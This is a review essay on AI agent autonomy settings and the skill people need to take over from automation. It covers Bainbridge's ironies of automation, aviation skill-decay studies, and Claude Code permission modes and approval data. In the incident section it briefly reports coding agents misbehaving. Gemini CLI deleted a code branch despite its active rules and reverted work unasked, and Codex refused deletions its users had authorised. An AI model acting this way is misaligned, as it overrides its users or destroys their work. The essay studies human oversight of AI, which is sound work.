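# User-Chosen AI Autonomy and the Skills People Need to Take Over

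## What an autonomy setting is and what taking over requires

Many automated systems let users choose how much of a task to hand over. A pilot can fly by hand or engage the autopilot. An AI coding agent writes and runs code to carry out a request, and a programmer can choose to approve each step or let it run without approval. Handing over more saves effort, but users then do the work less often, and they usually must still step in when the system fails. Psychologists and engineers were already discussing how this problem affected control rooms and cockpits in the early 1980s, and AI agents have since brought it to software and other desk work.

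Suppose an engineer looks after the payment service of an online shop. In January she sets a coding agent to act without asking her, and for months it successfully fixes bugs, installs updates and restarts whatever crashes. In June the service begins to lose orders. The agent tries several repairs, but none of them works. The engineer now has to find the fault herself, in code she mostly hasn't read, some of which was written after she last worked on the service by hand. How well she copes depends partly on how those months affected her skills.

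### Levels, settings, delegation and takeover

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its design lets it operate without its user's involvement. This extent is the system's *autonomy level*, and the definition also applies to an autopilot or a car. Autonomy level is distinct from ability, since a very capable agent has a low autonomy level if it must consult its user before every action, while a mediocre one can run alone on simple, well-defined jobs. Some researchers use "autonomy" to mean ability, which users cannot adjust with a setting. For example, *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) measures autonomy by how well agents perform as tasks grow more complex.

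An *autonomy setting* is the control a user or an organisation uses to choose the level of autonomy. The engineer chose *auto-approve*, which lets an AI agent act without asking permission for each step. A setting's label doesn't always match what the system does. Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, reconstructed 30 incidents that users of three coding agents had reported publicly. Some users had given OpenAI's Codex full access and told it never to ask for approval, but it kept rejecting deletions they had expressly authorised because a hidden policy overrode the visible setting. Another user had the opposite problem with Google's Gemini CLI, which listed 14 rules against dangerous commands as active but then twice deleted a branch of the code.

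*Delegation* is handing a task, or part of it, to the system. In a *takeover*, a person resumes a task the system was doing, either because the system prompts them or because they judge it is time. In *Level 2 driving*, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible for the driving. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, describes the driver's role as "You Drive, You Monitor". At Level 3, the system drives and the driver must take over when prompted. An *oversight role* is any job or duty to watch an automated system and to correct it, stop it or take over from it. The Level 2 driver has one, and so does the engineer, even if her job description doesn't mention it.

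### The four steps of a takeover

*Takeover competence* is the ability to notice a failure, diagnose it and carry on the task without the system. Carrying on means choosing what to do and then doing it, so a takeover has four steps: notice, diagnose, decide and act. They correspond to four of the five functions in Whaley, Xing and colleagues (2016), *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis*, a review of research for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on how control-room crews think and work. (The fifth is teamwork.)

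To notice a problem, the engineer has to be looking, or have an alarm that makes her look, and she has to know that a small rise in abandoned orders matters. In 16 of Yan's 30 incidents, the person noticed only after the damage, and in none of the 30 did anyone notice before the agent began to act. These figures are weak evidence of how often people notice in time, because someone who catches a problem early has less reason to file a report.

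Diagnosis requires reasoning from a mental model, which is a working understanding of how the system operates. The NRC review describes a repeated process in which a person forms an explanation that fits the facts, uses it to decide where to look next, and checks it against what they find. An engineer who knows how a payment passes through the service can get from "orders are failing" to a few possible causes. Without that knowledge, she can read every log and still not know what went wrong.

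Deciding takes judgement about goals and options. The engineer could restore last month's version of the service, which is quick but throws away everything added since, or repair the fault in place while customers wait. Written procedures help, but when they do not cover the situation, operators have to rely on what they know.

Acting requires practice at carrying out the task, by hand in a cockpit or through commands and code at a keyboard. The errors here differ in that they occur when a skilled person is distracted and does something she did not intend or forgets a step.

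People work on several of these steps at once and return to earlier ones, and a failed repair is a clue to the fault. Separating the steps is still useful because a person may lose one kind of skill and keep another. The engineer, for example, might still write code as fluently as ever but not know what code to write.

### Stopping a system is easier than replacing it

Stopping an agent requires much less than taking over its work. A person has to notice that something is wrong and know where the button is. At the highest autonomy level that Feng and colleagues describe, the user's only control is an emergency off-switch, which they can press without knowing how to do the agent's work.

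Whether stopping is enough depends on the task. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial control rooms, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote that where shutdown is simple and inexpensive, the plant can shut itself down and nobody needs to take over in a hurry. An aircraft in flight cannot be shut down, so someone or something has to keep flying it. For failures that unfold within seconds, she thought only a reliable automatic response would do. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. The payment service falls between these cases because switching off the agent does no harm, but the shop is still losing orders.

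Stopping an agent can take almost no skill and still leave the user with a problem that takes a lot of skill to diagnose. One Gemini CLI user in Yan's collection typed "STOP" when the agent began making edits the user had not requested. The agent stopped editing, then ran a command to undo its changes without checking whether the user had unsaved work. A Codex user restarted the program after finishing a job and found that an old checkpoint and a Continue button had replaced the newer conversation. The user did not press the button, because replaying the old step might have repeated work with real effects. Across the 30 incidents, people's interventions contained the problem fully in 6, partly in 8, and failed in another 8. Yan chose the cases for their detail, so these counts are not failure rates.

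### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's paper is still the usual starting point for people worried about automation and skill. She argues that designers who see the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator still has to check that the automatic system is working, and take over or call someone who can when it is not.

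When an operator has to take over a plant, something has probably gone wrong, and the usual actions may not be the right ones. So the operator ought to be more skilled and less busy than average at that moment.

But skill depends on use. Bainbridge cited studies in which experienced operators moved a process from one level to another smoothly, in a few actions, while inexperienced operators overshot the target and swung back and forth around it. Fine control of timing fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may now perform like an inexperienced operator. She thought knowledge was just as vulnerable to disuse. People recall best what they use often, and they come to understand a process by trying things and seeing what happens, which a classroom course cannot replace.

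Some of the knowledge an operator needs also goes out of date within an hour. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before they were due to take over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must respond to an alarm immediately doesn't have that time.

Monitoring a system is also no substitute for operating it. Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Alarms can replace this watch, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Managers can require operators to keep a log, but operators can write down the numbers without taking them in. The problem is harder when a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than a person. The operator then cannot check the decisions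 as they are made, and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

Together, these premises mean that automation takes away the frequent, easier work that kept operators in practice and leaves them the rare, hard work that requires that practice. Better automation makes this worse because operators have to step in less often. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. She also passed on a concern that the next generation would never have the chance to build the skills that the people monitoring plants in her day had gained as manual operators.

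Bainbridge acknowledged some of her argument's limits. Where alarms go off all day, operators get plenty of practice in normal work. Her premise about physical skill has also held up less well than her premise about knowledge. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sums up later aviation research as finding that manual skills stay largely intact while diagnosis and deciding what to do next suffer. The argument is even weaker evidence about software. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes, Bainbridge's material is industrial and predates modern AI, so applying it to code review is an analogy. The analogy gives good reason to expect engineers to get worse at finding faults, but researchers have to measure whether they do, and how fast.

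In Bainbridge's plants, the designer usually decided how to divide the work between person and machine, whereas an autonomy setting lets the user decide, and so choose how much practice to keep. Some operators were already making this choice by 1983. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

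### Disengagement, skill decay and missed learning

A person can take over badly for different reasons. One is *disengagement*, when attention drifts away from a task that automation is performing. For example, a driver using Level 2 automation on a quiet motorway starts thinking about dinner and is late to see the brake lights ahead. His driving skill hasn't changed, and his attention can return within moments, though he may need longer to work out what the traffic around him is doing.

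*Skill decay* is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. A year ago the engineer could trace a failed payment in minutes, but now she cannot remember where to begin. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that each act of delegation may be reasonable and efficient on its own, but the harm builds up over many of them.

*Missed learning* is the failure to acquire a skill because the system did the work that would have taught it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an operator with no formal training in software engineering who used a coding agent to build a healthcare platform that is now in real use. She could not have implemented it alone. Writing it by hand would have taught anyone a good deal of programming. If the agent fails, she has no earlier programming skill to recover.

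All three can occur in the same person. The engineer may have stopped watching the service, become worse at finding faults, and never learned the parts that the agent added since January. But researchers need different evidence for each. They can observe disengagement while the system is running, from where people look and how quickly they respond when it fails. For skill decay, they have to measure *unassisted performance*, which is how well a person does the task with the system switched off. They have to test the same people before and after a period of use, preferably alongside others who kept practising. Asking people about their own skills is a poor substitute. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) warns that professionals may not know how far their skills have decayed, and often play it down. Missed learning leaves no earlier performance to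 compare with, so researchers have to compare learners who had the system with learners who did not, again with the system off.

Surveys that find weaker critical thinking among heavy users of AI at a single point in time do not establish that anyone's skill declined, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes in its review of the evidence. People who find critical thinking hard may use AI more.

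Writers on AI often treat skill atrophy, reduced vigilance and the failure to develop basic skills as one problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's irony to AI agents, lists all three problems in one short section, and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". The grouping does little harm in that paper, because any of the three makes a person a worse overseer. But it misleads when someone cites a study of one as proof of another. Evidence that drivers look away from the road doesn't show that they have forgotten how to drive, and evidence that students learn less with a chatbot doesn't show that a surgeon with twenty years' experience is getting worse.

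The remedies differ too. A warning sound or a change of duties may restore attention, but neither helps someone who looks up promptly and cannot make sense of what she sees. *AI as Teammate* says the remedy for skill decay is straightforward in principle, which is to restore the practice that delegation displaced. Someone who never learned the skill has no earlier practice to restore, so she needs teaching, which takes longer and requires a teacher who can still do the work without AI.

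## How users set the level, and how their settings change

The engineer at the online shop set her agent to auto-approve in January and left it there, although some of her other options would have kept her more involved.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels of autonomy, each named after the role left to the user. To hold ability constant, it describes the same imaginary agent responding at each level to the same request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

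At the lowest level, the user is an *operator*. She plans the work and does most of it, and the agent helps when she asks. She might decide to read some reports before looking for data. The agent offers search queries, summarises a page at the press of a key and suggests how to finish a line of code. It may propose an action, but it acts only if she agrees. She needs no special control to intervene because she never handed the work over.

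A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it directly and divides up the tasks. She might give the agent the reports to read and keep the data analysis for herself. They work in parallel, and she can take over a task at any time and finish it herself if she sees the agent repeating a search endlessly or inventing references.

When the user is a *consultant*, the agent plans and acts for long stretches and asks her for preferences and expert knowledge. She can pause it, comment on its output and request changes, but she may not be able to take control directly or edit what it produces. If she can't, she has to describe even a mistake she could fix in a minute and wait for the agent to fix it.

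The agent asks an *approver* for input only when it can't get past an obstacle alone, such as a login page, or needs permission for a consequential action. It shows her its plan but doesn't ask for feedback. A consultant's agent might ask what the final report should look like, whereas an approver's agent picks a format and asks her to confirm it. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers who stop paying attention will agree to anything.

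The *observer* has the least to do. The agent plans, acts and works around obstacles by itself, while the user can read a log of its activity and press the emergency off-switch.

The paper recommends the two lowest levels for people who are building skills, because at those levels users still do part of the task themselves. A collaborating agent could leave them the parts most worth practising. From the third level up, a user may have the skills to take over but no control that lets her do so.

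Users also often choose under a ceiling set by their employer. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the oil company ExxonMobil sets one. Zheng and colleagues object that the five roles come with no procedure for deciding which role is appropriate. In their own scheme, reviewers first rate what an agent can do, which determines the highest level it could have. They then choose the level it may have, which can be much lower, based on the risk, who will answer for mistakes, and whether the agent's actions can be undone. For example, a programmer can reverse a change to a code repository, but nobody can undo a command that a chemical process has already carried out. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay at the lowest three of their five levels, where people do the work with the agent's help, take its advice or supervise it.

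### The permission modes of a coding agent

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has an autonomy setting with six main options, which Anthropic calls permission modes. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists what the agent may do in each of them without asking:

| Mode | What the agent does without asking |
| :--- | :--- |
| Manual | Reads files |
| Accept edits | Reads and edits files, and runs common file commands |
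| Plan | Reads and explores, then proposes a plan; it normally edits nothing until the user approves |
| Auto | Almost everything, unless a second AI model blocks it |
| Don't ask | Only what needs no approval or what the user approved in advance; the program refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything, with almost no safety checks |

Users can switch between most of these modes during a session with a keyboard shortcut. They can also add rules, and a rule that forbids an action applies in every mode. Telling the agent what not to do is less reliable because, according to Anthropic, the program enforces permission rules, while an instruction in the conversation only influences what the model tries to do. In auto mode, the second model treats "don't push" as a reason to block the agent from publishing code, but the instruction can stop working if the program drops that message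 when shortening a long conversation.

By default, new Claude Code users now delegate decisions that they would have had to choose to delegate in February 2026. At that time, Claude Code asked new users to approve each action unless they chose otherwise. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview that users had to turn on. In August, it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's latest documentation, auto mode is now the normal starting mode on every plan in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. Users who had already chosen another mode keep it, and administrators can turn auto mode off.

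Some of the prompts also let the user raise the autonomy level. When the agent asks to run a command, one of the answers approves the command and switches the session to auto mode. The first answer to a proposed plan usually does the same.

Even in Manual mode, the agent normally works out the change and writes it, and the user reads and approves it. None of these modes makes her an operator. They mainly determine how often she checks the agent's work, so choosing a more cautious mode doesn't make her write more code. She can still edit files herself in any mode, and can therefore take over, but she gets practice writing code only if she chooses to.

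### When the system changes the level

Researchers call automation *adaptable* if the user changes the level and *adaptive* if the system changes it, for example in response to events or the user's performance. The user and the system can also share the decision. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* describes arrangements in which each suggests changes and approves the other's suggestions.

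Claude Code is mostly adaptable but partly adaptive. If the second model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the program goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

Laboratory comparisons don't show that either adaptive or adaptable systems are better overall. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues had people do three tasks at once: watch an automated system for failures, manage resources, and do a tracking task that could run automatically. In the first experiment, the system used recordings of participants' brain activity to decide when to automate the tracking. In the second, participants could decide for themselves. Those who had this control did worse at managing resources and reported a higher workload. Across the two experiments,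 people using the adaptive system were also more aware of the gauge settings. One likely reason is that choosing the level adds a fourth task.

By contrast, no way of setting the level of automation clearly led to the best performance in a simulation of a highly automated industrial process. Thirty-six people trained for three hours and then worked through a four-hour session, partly in noise. Some set the level themselves, while for others it changed in response to events or to their own performance. The people who set the level themselves managed the system more actively and felt more confident, and those whose performance triggered the changes reported the most workload, fatigue and anxiety. An exploratory experiment on people assembling products with a robot also found no consistent advantage for user-set or automatically adjusted levels.

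The trigger for a change may therefore matter as much as who makes it. None of these comparisons lasted long enough to show whether people keep more of their skill when they set the level themselves.

### What users choose as they gain experience

The best data on the choices people make in their own work come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed Claude Code use up to early 2026, when users still had to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

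Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. Users with around 10 sessions did so in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January.

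Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they rarely have to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users supervise the agent as actively as before but choose better moments to do it.

The figures are also consistent with users checking less. A user who approves every step can reject an action at the prompt, while a user on auto-approve has to interrupt to stop it, so some of the rise in interruptions would occur even if people objected no more often than before. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The people at the two ends of the chart also differ. It covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published in February was averaging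 about five a day or more. These heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, users had enough help to continue on their own, and in another 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves, such as testing the code. Users in these last two groups took over the work and presumably still knew how to do it. The percentages are approximate because Claude, Anthropic's AI model, sorted the interruptions into categories.

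Other figures from the same analysis suggest that people are less involved in harder work. Among developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be at least somewhat involved in 87% of the agents' simplest actions but only 67% of those serving complex goals. Anthropic explains that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Among its own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct.

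### Better-aimed supervision or less checking?

Knowing how many of the agent's mistakes people catch under each setting would help us choose between these readings. Later figures provide some of this information for people who approve each step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts concern safe, routine commands, so a high rate is expected even from careful users. But the company also ran an experiment in which the correct response was to deny permission.

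A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This quick decline looks like disengagement, since people don't forget within one session what a dangerous command looks like.

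The testers worked in an artificial environment on code that wasn't theirs, so they may have been less careful than the engineer would be with the shop's payment service. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was changing the default. Still, the gap is too large for somewhat more careful users to close. The software developer Simon Willison, who accepts that constant approval requests wear people down, points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

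Many users had already stopped answering the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the program not to ask again about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). By June 2026, about half of active users of the terminal version had written rules approving some shell commands in advance. Many of those rules allowed almost anything, so a session labelled Manual could be close to auto-approve.

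Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A user may reject a plan only because she wanted something else, but she at least had to form an opinion about it.

These findings suggest that users who switch to auto-approve give up less checking than it might seem, because most of them were hardly checking individual steps before. The findings don't show that these users have become good at watching the agent and stepping in at the right time, because Anthropic has measured how often they interrupt but not how many mistakes they miss.

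Auto mode can't replace that kind of supervision, because the second model checks for destructive or irreversible actions and for data leaving the user's systems. A bug fix that silently drops one order in fifty would probably pass. The engineer still has to notice the bad fix, and she may have more changes to review. Anthropic reports that people using auto mode at business customers that adopted it submit about 25% more code changes.

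Anthropic also cautions that these patterns may not carry over to other work. Software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before they release it. When checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it, users may be slower to hand over control, or may supervise differently. Later sections discuss why users might gradually delegate more even when nobody changes the default.

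### What a higher level costs when automation fails

Whether checking less matters depends on what happens when the automation goes wrong. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the best-known result about older kinds of automation, from a 2014 meta-analysis (a combined analysis of earlier experiments) by Linda Onnasch and colleagues. They call it the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while the system functioned. When it failed, they performed worse, and they had also been less aware of what was going on.

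The meta-analysis covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of a step, or if it also handled later steps, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. The researchers ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and calculated how closely that ranking matched the ranking of people's performance, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after people had to resume the task by hand, although only nine experiments measured the latter and only five of those showed a decline.

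The decline was largest, averaging −0.90, when the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. This average comes from very few experiments, but a plausible explanation is that people who choose the actions themselves have to keep track of the situation. If the same is true of coding agents, a user takes on much of the risk as soon as she lets the agent decide what to do. This happens even in manual mode, where the agent proposes each action and she can only accept or refuse it.

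Most participants in these experiments were students who had learned the task for the study, and professionals may cope better. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear power plant crews in a full simulator. With more automation, the crews were more aware of the situation and performed no worse when something failed.

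Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test. The simulator's automation helped crews follow procedures, and it never failed. A valve in the plant failed instead, and it would not be surprising if a crew with better software handled a broken valve at least as well. They also object that the awareness measure covered which readings were important, not their current values, and that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. As automation increased, the crews did report more of the problems that come with being left out of the task. Still, Wickens and colleagues concede that the 2014 analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, and they consider it an open question whether the effect occurs there.

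The objection about the valve is the strongest, and the same distinction applies to the engineer. If the shop's payment provider has an outage and her agent is working well, more automation probably helps her. She is worse off when the agent has misunderstood the fault and keeps making the wrong repair, because she has to work out both what is wrong with the service and what the agent has done to it. Slides from NASA suggest that transparency can reduce the harm from such failures by helping people stay aware of the situation.

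These experiments measured how people coped after a short period with automation, so they are mainly evidence about lost awareness, not skill decay.

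## How flying skills decay in automated cockpits

The experiments on levels of automation lasted hours, but skills take weeks, months or years to decay. Researchers have looked for longer-term evidence mostly in aviation, where airline pilots learn to fly by hand and then spend much of their careers supervising computers that fly for them. In a simulator, researchers can switch the computers off and see what the pilots can still do.

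### What people forget when they stop flying

In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer published the classic experiment on forgetting how to fly. They trained people to fly by instruments, without relying on the view outside, then tested them again after four months without flying. People who had learned the hand-eye skills well, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, kept most of them. They were much worse at remembering the steps of a procedure, tracking which ones they had done, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising that something was wrong. Gawron (2019), in *The Doing*, a review of skill-retention research, adds that they lost more of the emergency procedures than of the procedures used in normal manoeuvring. Those who had done ten training runs still flew better after the break than those who had done five.

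US rules follow a similar pattern, as Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still legally fly alone in good visibility, but loses the right to fly on instruments, which takes more thought, after six months.

In another early experiment, on simulated space flight, people's control of the vehicle got only moderately worse over three months without practice, but their performance of procedures had dropped sharply after one month. However, Gawron quotes a 1976 review by Prophet, who saw no fundamental difference in how people forget the two kinds of task once he accounted for how well organised each task was. One way to read this is that an aircraft drifting off course shows the pilot what to correct, whereas nothing in the cockpit may prompt the next step of a half-remembered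 procedure. If so, skills are most at risk when the situation gives few reminders of what to do.

The largest estimate of how fast skills fade comes from *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 1,344 results from 457 reports. It covers skills with a physical component, from medical procedures to sports. On average, people lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about six and a half months without using the skill, and half of the speed after about 13 months. Working from the same number of reports, Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, calculated how much loss to expect after breaks of different lengths:

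| What is lost | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Accuracy | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.18 | 2.12 |
| Speed | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.66 |
| Performance on measures that mix the two | 0.77 | 0.96 | 1.33 | 2.07 |

Skill loss is measured in standard deviations, which describe how much people differ from one another. Someone who is average at the end of training and then loses one standard deviation would rank at about the 16th percentile of newly trained people.

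These averages combine very different tasks. Nearly half of the breaks lasted less than a week, and only 14 of 493 lasted more than a year. People lost accuracy more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones, and more slowly if they could occasionally perform the task. A working pilot would therefore probably lose less than the table suggests.

The analysis leaves out purely mental skills, so it can't show whether they fade faster. A 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues included them and found a loss of about one standard deviation within the first week. When Tatel repeated it using only skills with a substantial physical component, the loss of accuracy in the first week was just 0.13. That fits the idea that knowledge fades first, although the two analyses also used different sets of studies.

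In the 1998 analysis, longer breaks didn't always mean larger losses. The average loss was 0.65 after breaks of one to three months, 1.39 after three to six, and 1.03 after six to twelve. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which combined 111 results on workplace training, also found no clear linear relationship between break length and skill loss. An airline can't use these figures to determine how many months its pilots can go without practice before they lose too much skill.

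Wijlens (2019), in *Objective Evaluation of the Retention of Manual Control Skills*, trained 38 novices to keep a simulated aircraft level and retested them over six months. Their skills appeared to decay quickly at first and then more slowly, and the novices relearned them faster than they had first learned them. Faster relearning shortens refresher training, but it doesn't help a pilot whose autopilot has just disconnected.

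### Sixteen pilots without their automation

Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots who flew Boeing 747-400s for US airlines. The pilots had flown 17,844 hours on average, 623 of them in the past year, but had done little of that flying unaided. An autopilot moves the controls and an autothrottle sets the engine power. If the pilot steers, a flight director shows which control inputs to make. A flight management computer follows a route that the crew programs before departure and shows the aircraft's position on a map. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and flight director off, and none kept up the older method of navigating by radio beacons.

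The researchers expected the pilots' manual skills to last. They thought the mental skills might last too, as long as the pilots followed along and checked the computer's work, as airline procedures require.

Each pilot spent about five hours in the study, flying a full simulator around Memphis, an airport most had never used. A second pilot carried out routine requests but did not point out problems or suggest solutions. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether the pilot was thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something else.

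To test hand flying, the researchers used the computer to manage the route and varied the other systems. The pilots flew with the autopilot on, then by hand with the flight director and autothrottle, and then by hand with only the basic instruments and manual control of the power. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or went so far off course that the needle reached the end of its scale.

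Most pilots flew well by hand. On arrival, they missed 10% of their assigned altitudes in both manual conditions and 2% with the autopilot, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. They made few errors on the approach to the runway. Their main difficulty came in the missed approach, the busy climb away after abandoning a landing. There they missed 38% of assigned speeds on basic instruments, compared with 6% when they had the flight director. (These figures are from the paper's table. Its text describes the difference the other way round.)

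Navigation went worse. The researchers took away the flight management computer and had the pilots find their way with radio beacons and paper charts. All but one could tune the beacon, and all but one could fly to it, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. Their mistakes came later:

- Four pilots failed to start a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart.
- Four did not set the final approach course printed on the chart.
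- Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing.
- Three went below the minimum altitude.
- Six failed to fly the published heading afterwards.

Fifteen of the 16 pilots made at least one of the navigation errors that the researchers listed. They had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next, which the computer normally does for them.

The last test consisted of three instrument failures. Without telling the pilots, the researchers had disabled the system that would have warned them.

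| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the problem | What happened to the flight |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Altimeter lagging | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator off | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings false | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% triggered the stall warning |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. As a stall approaches, a device called a stick shaker rattles the control column to warn the pilot. When given false airspeed readings, 15 of the 16 pilots flew slowly enough to set it off. Fourteen pilots lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five also added power. Half the pilots solved the problem after no more than two warnings, while the other half had between 4 and 13.

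Noticing the problem was the easiest of the four takeover steps for these pilots. Nearly all said that something was wrong, but many did not look at the instrument that would have shown what it was. Those who had practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher courses did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that the courses may cover only a few familiar failures.

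The pilots' minds wandered from the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and 7% of the time when they flew by hand on basic instruments. Mind-wandering was not significantly correlated with errors in hand flying, but pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = .56, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings were false (r = .76).

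Casner and colleagues suspect that these skills have decayed because pilots habitually let their minds wander while the computer works. But a pilot who was distracted or tired on the day would also have made more errors, even with no loss of skill. The correlations are also imprecise. With 16 pilots, an observed correlation of .56 is compatible with a true value from about .1 to .8.

A larger problem is that nobody had tested these pilots on the same tasks years earlier, and there was no comparison group still navigating by beacon. The mental tasks may have been harder than the hand-flying ones, so the pilots might always have done worse on them. False airspeed readings might have brought most crews of any era close to a stall. Three of the 16 pilots did not report much early training in handling confusing instrument readings, so some of what looks like decay may be skill they never had.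 The navigation results are the most persuasive, because all 16 had trained thoroughly with beacons and none had kept it up, though the size of the decline is still unknown.

### Recent practice and hand flying

Two larger studies found that hand flying does get worse without practice. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline, and published the results with colleagues in 2010. Just after passing their annual licence check, the pilots had to fly an approach in cloud and a crosswind, with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. They then had to climb away when they could not see the runway.

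An examiner rated 78% of the pilots as good and 22% as tolerable but weak. Total flying hours did not predict how well they flew, but the number of approaches they had flown by hand in the past month did. They had flown between none and ten such approaches, and three on average. Pilots with more recent practice kept a steadier airspeed (r = −.44, after allowing for total hours) and made fewer and smaller corrections with the controls. Years spent flying older, less automated aircraft somewhat affected how pilots handled the controls, but not how accurately the aircraft followed its path.

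Ebbatson compared recent practice with dozens of measures, so a few of the twelve significant correlations may be due to chance, though all twelve point the same way. It's also possible that pilots who fly well by hand choose to do it more often. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) is less open to that objection, because it compared groups whose schedules gave them different amounts of practice. In that study, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach by hand on basic instruments. Short-haul pilots, who made 16 or 17 landings a month, flew more accurately than long-haul pilots, who made two or three. Recent practice again predicted performance better than total experience or the time since flight school. But the two groups fly different aircraft, so practice may not explain the whole gap.

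In Ebbatson's sample, 77% of pilots thought that flying a highly automated aircraft had made them worse at flying by hand, though they may not know how much worse. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, found that airline pilots' basic instrument flying fell below the standard for an airline transport licence, and that those pilots had overrated their own flying.

These results conflict less with those of Casner and colleagues than they first seem to. Casner's team counted errors large enough to matter to a flight, while the other two studies measured how closely and smoothly pilots followed the correct path. Finer measures can detect a decline well before it becomes dangerous, and Casner's team also described their pilots' hand flying as a little rusty. Only two of their pilots ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, so the study had little chance of detecting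 a benefit from such practice.

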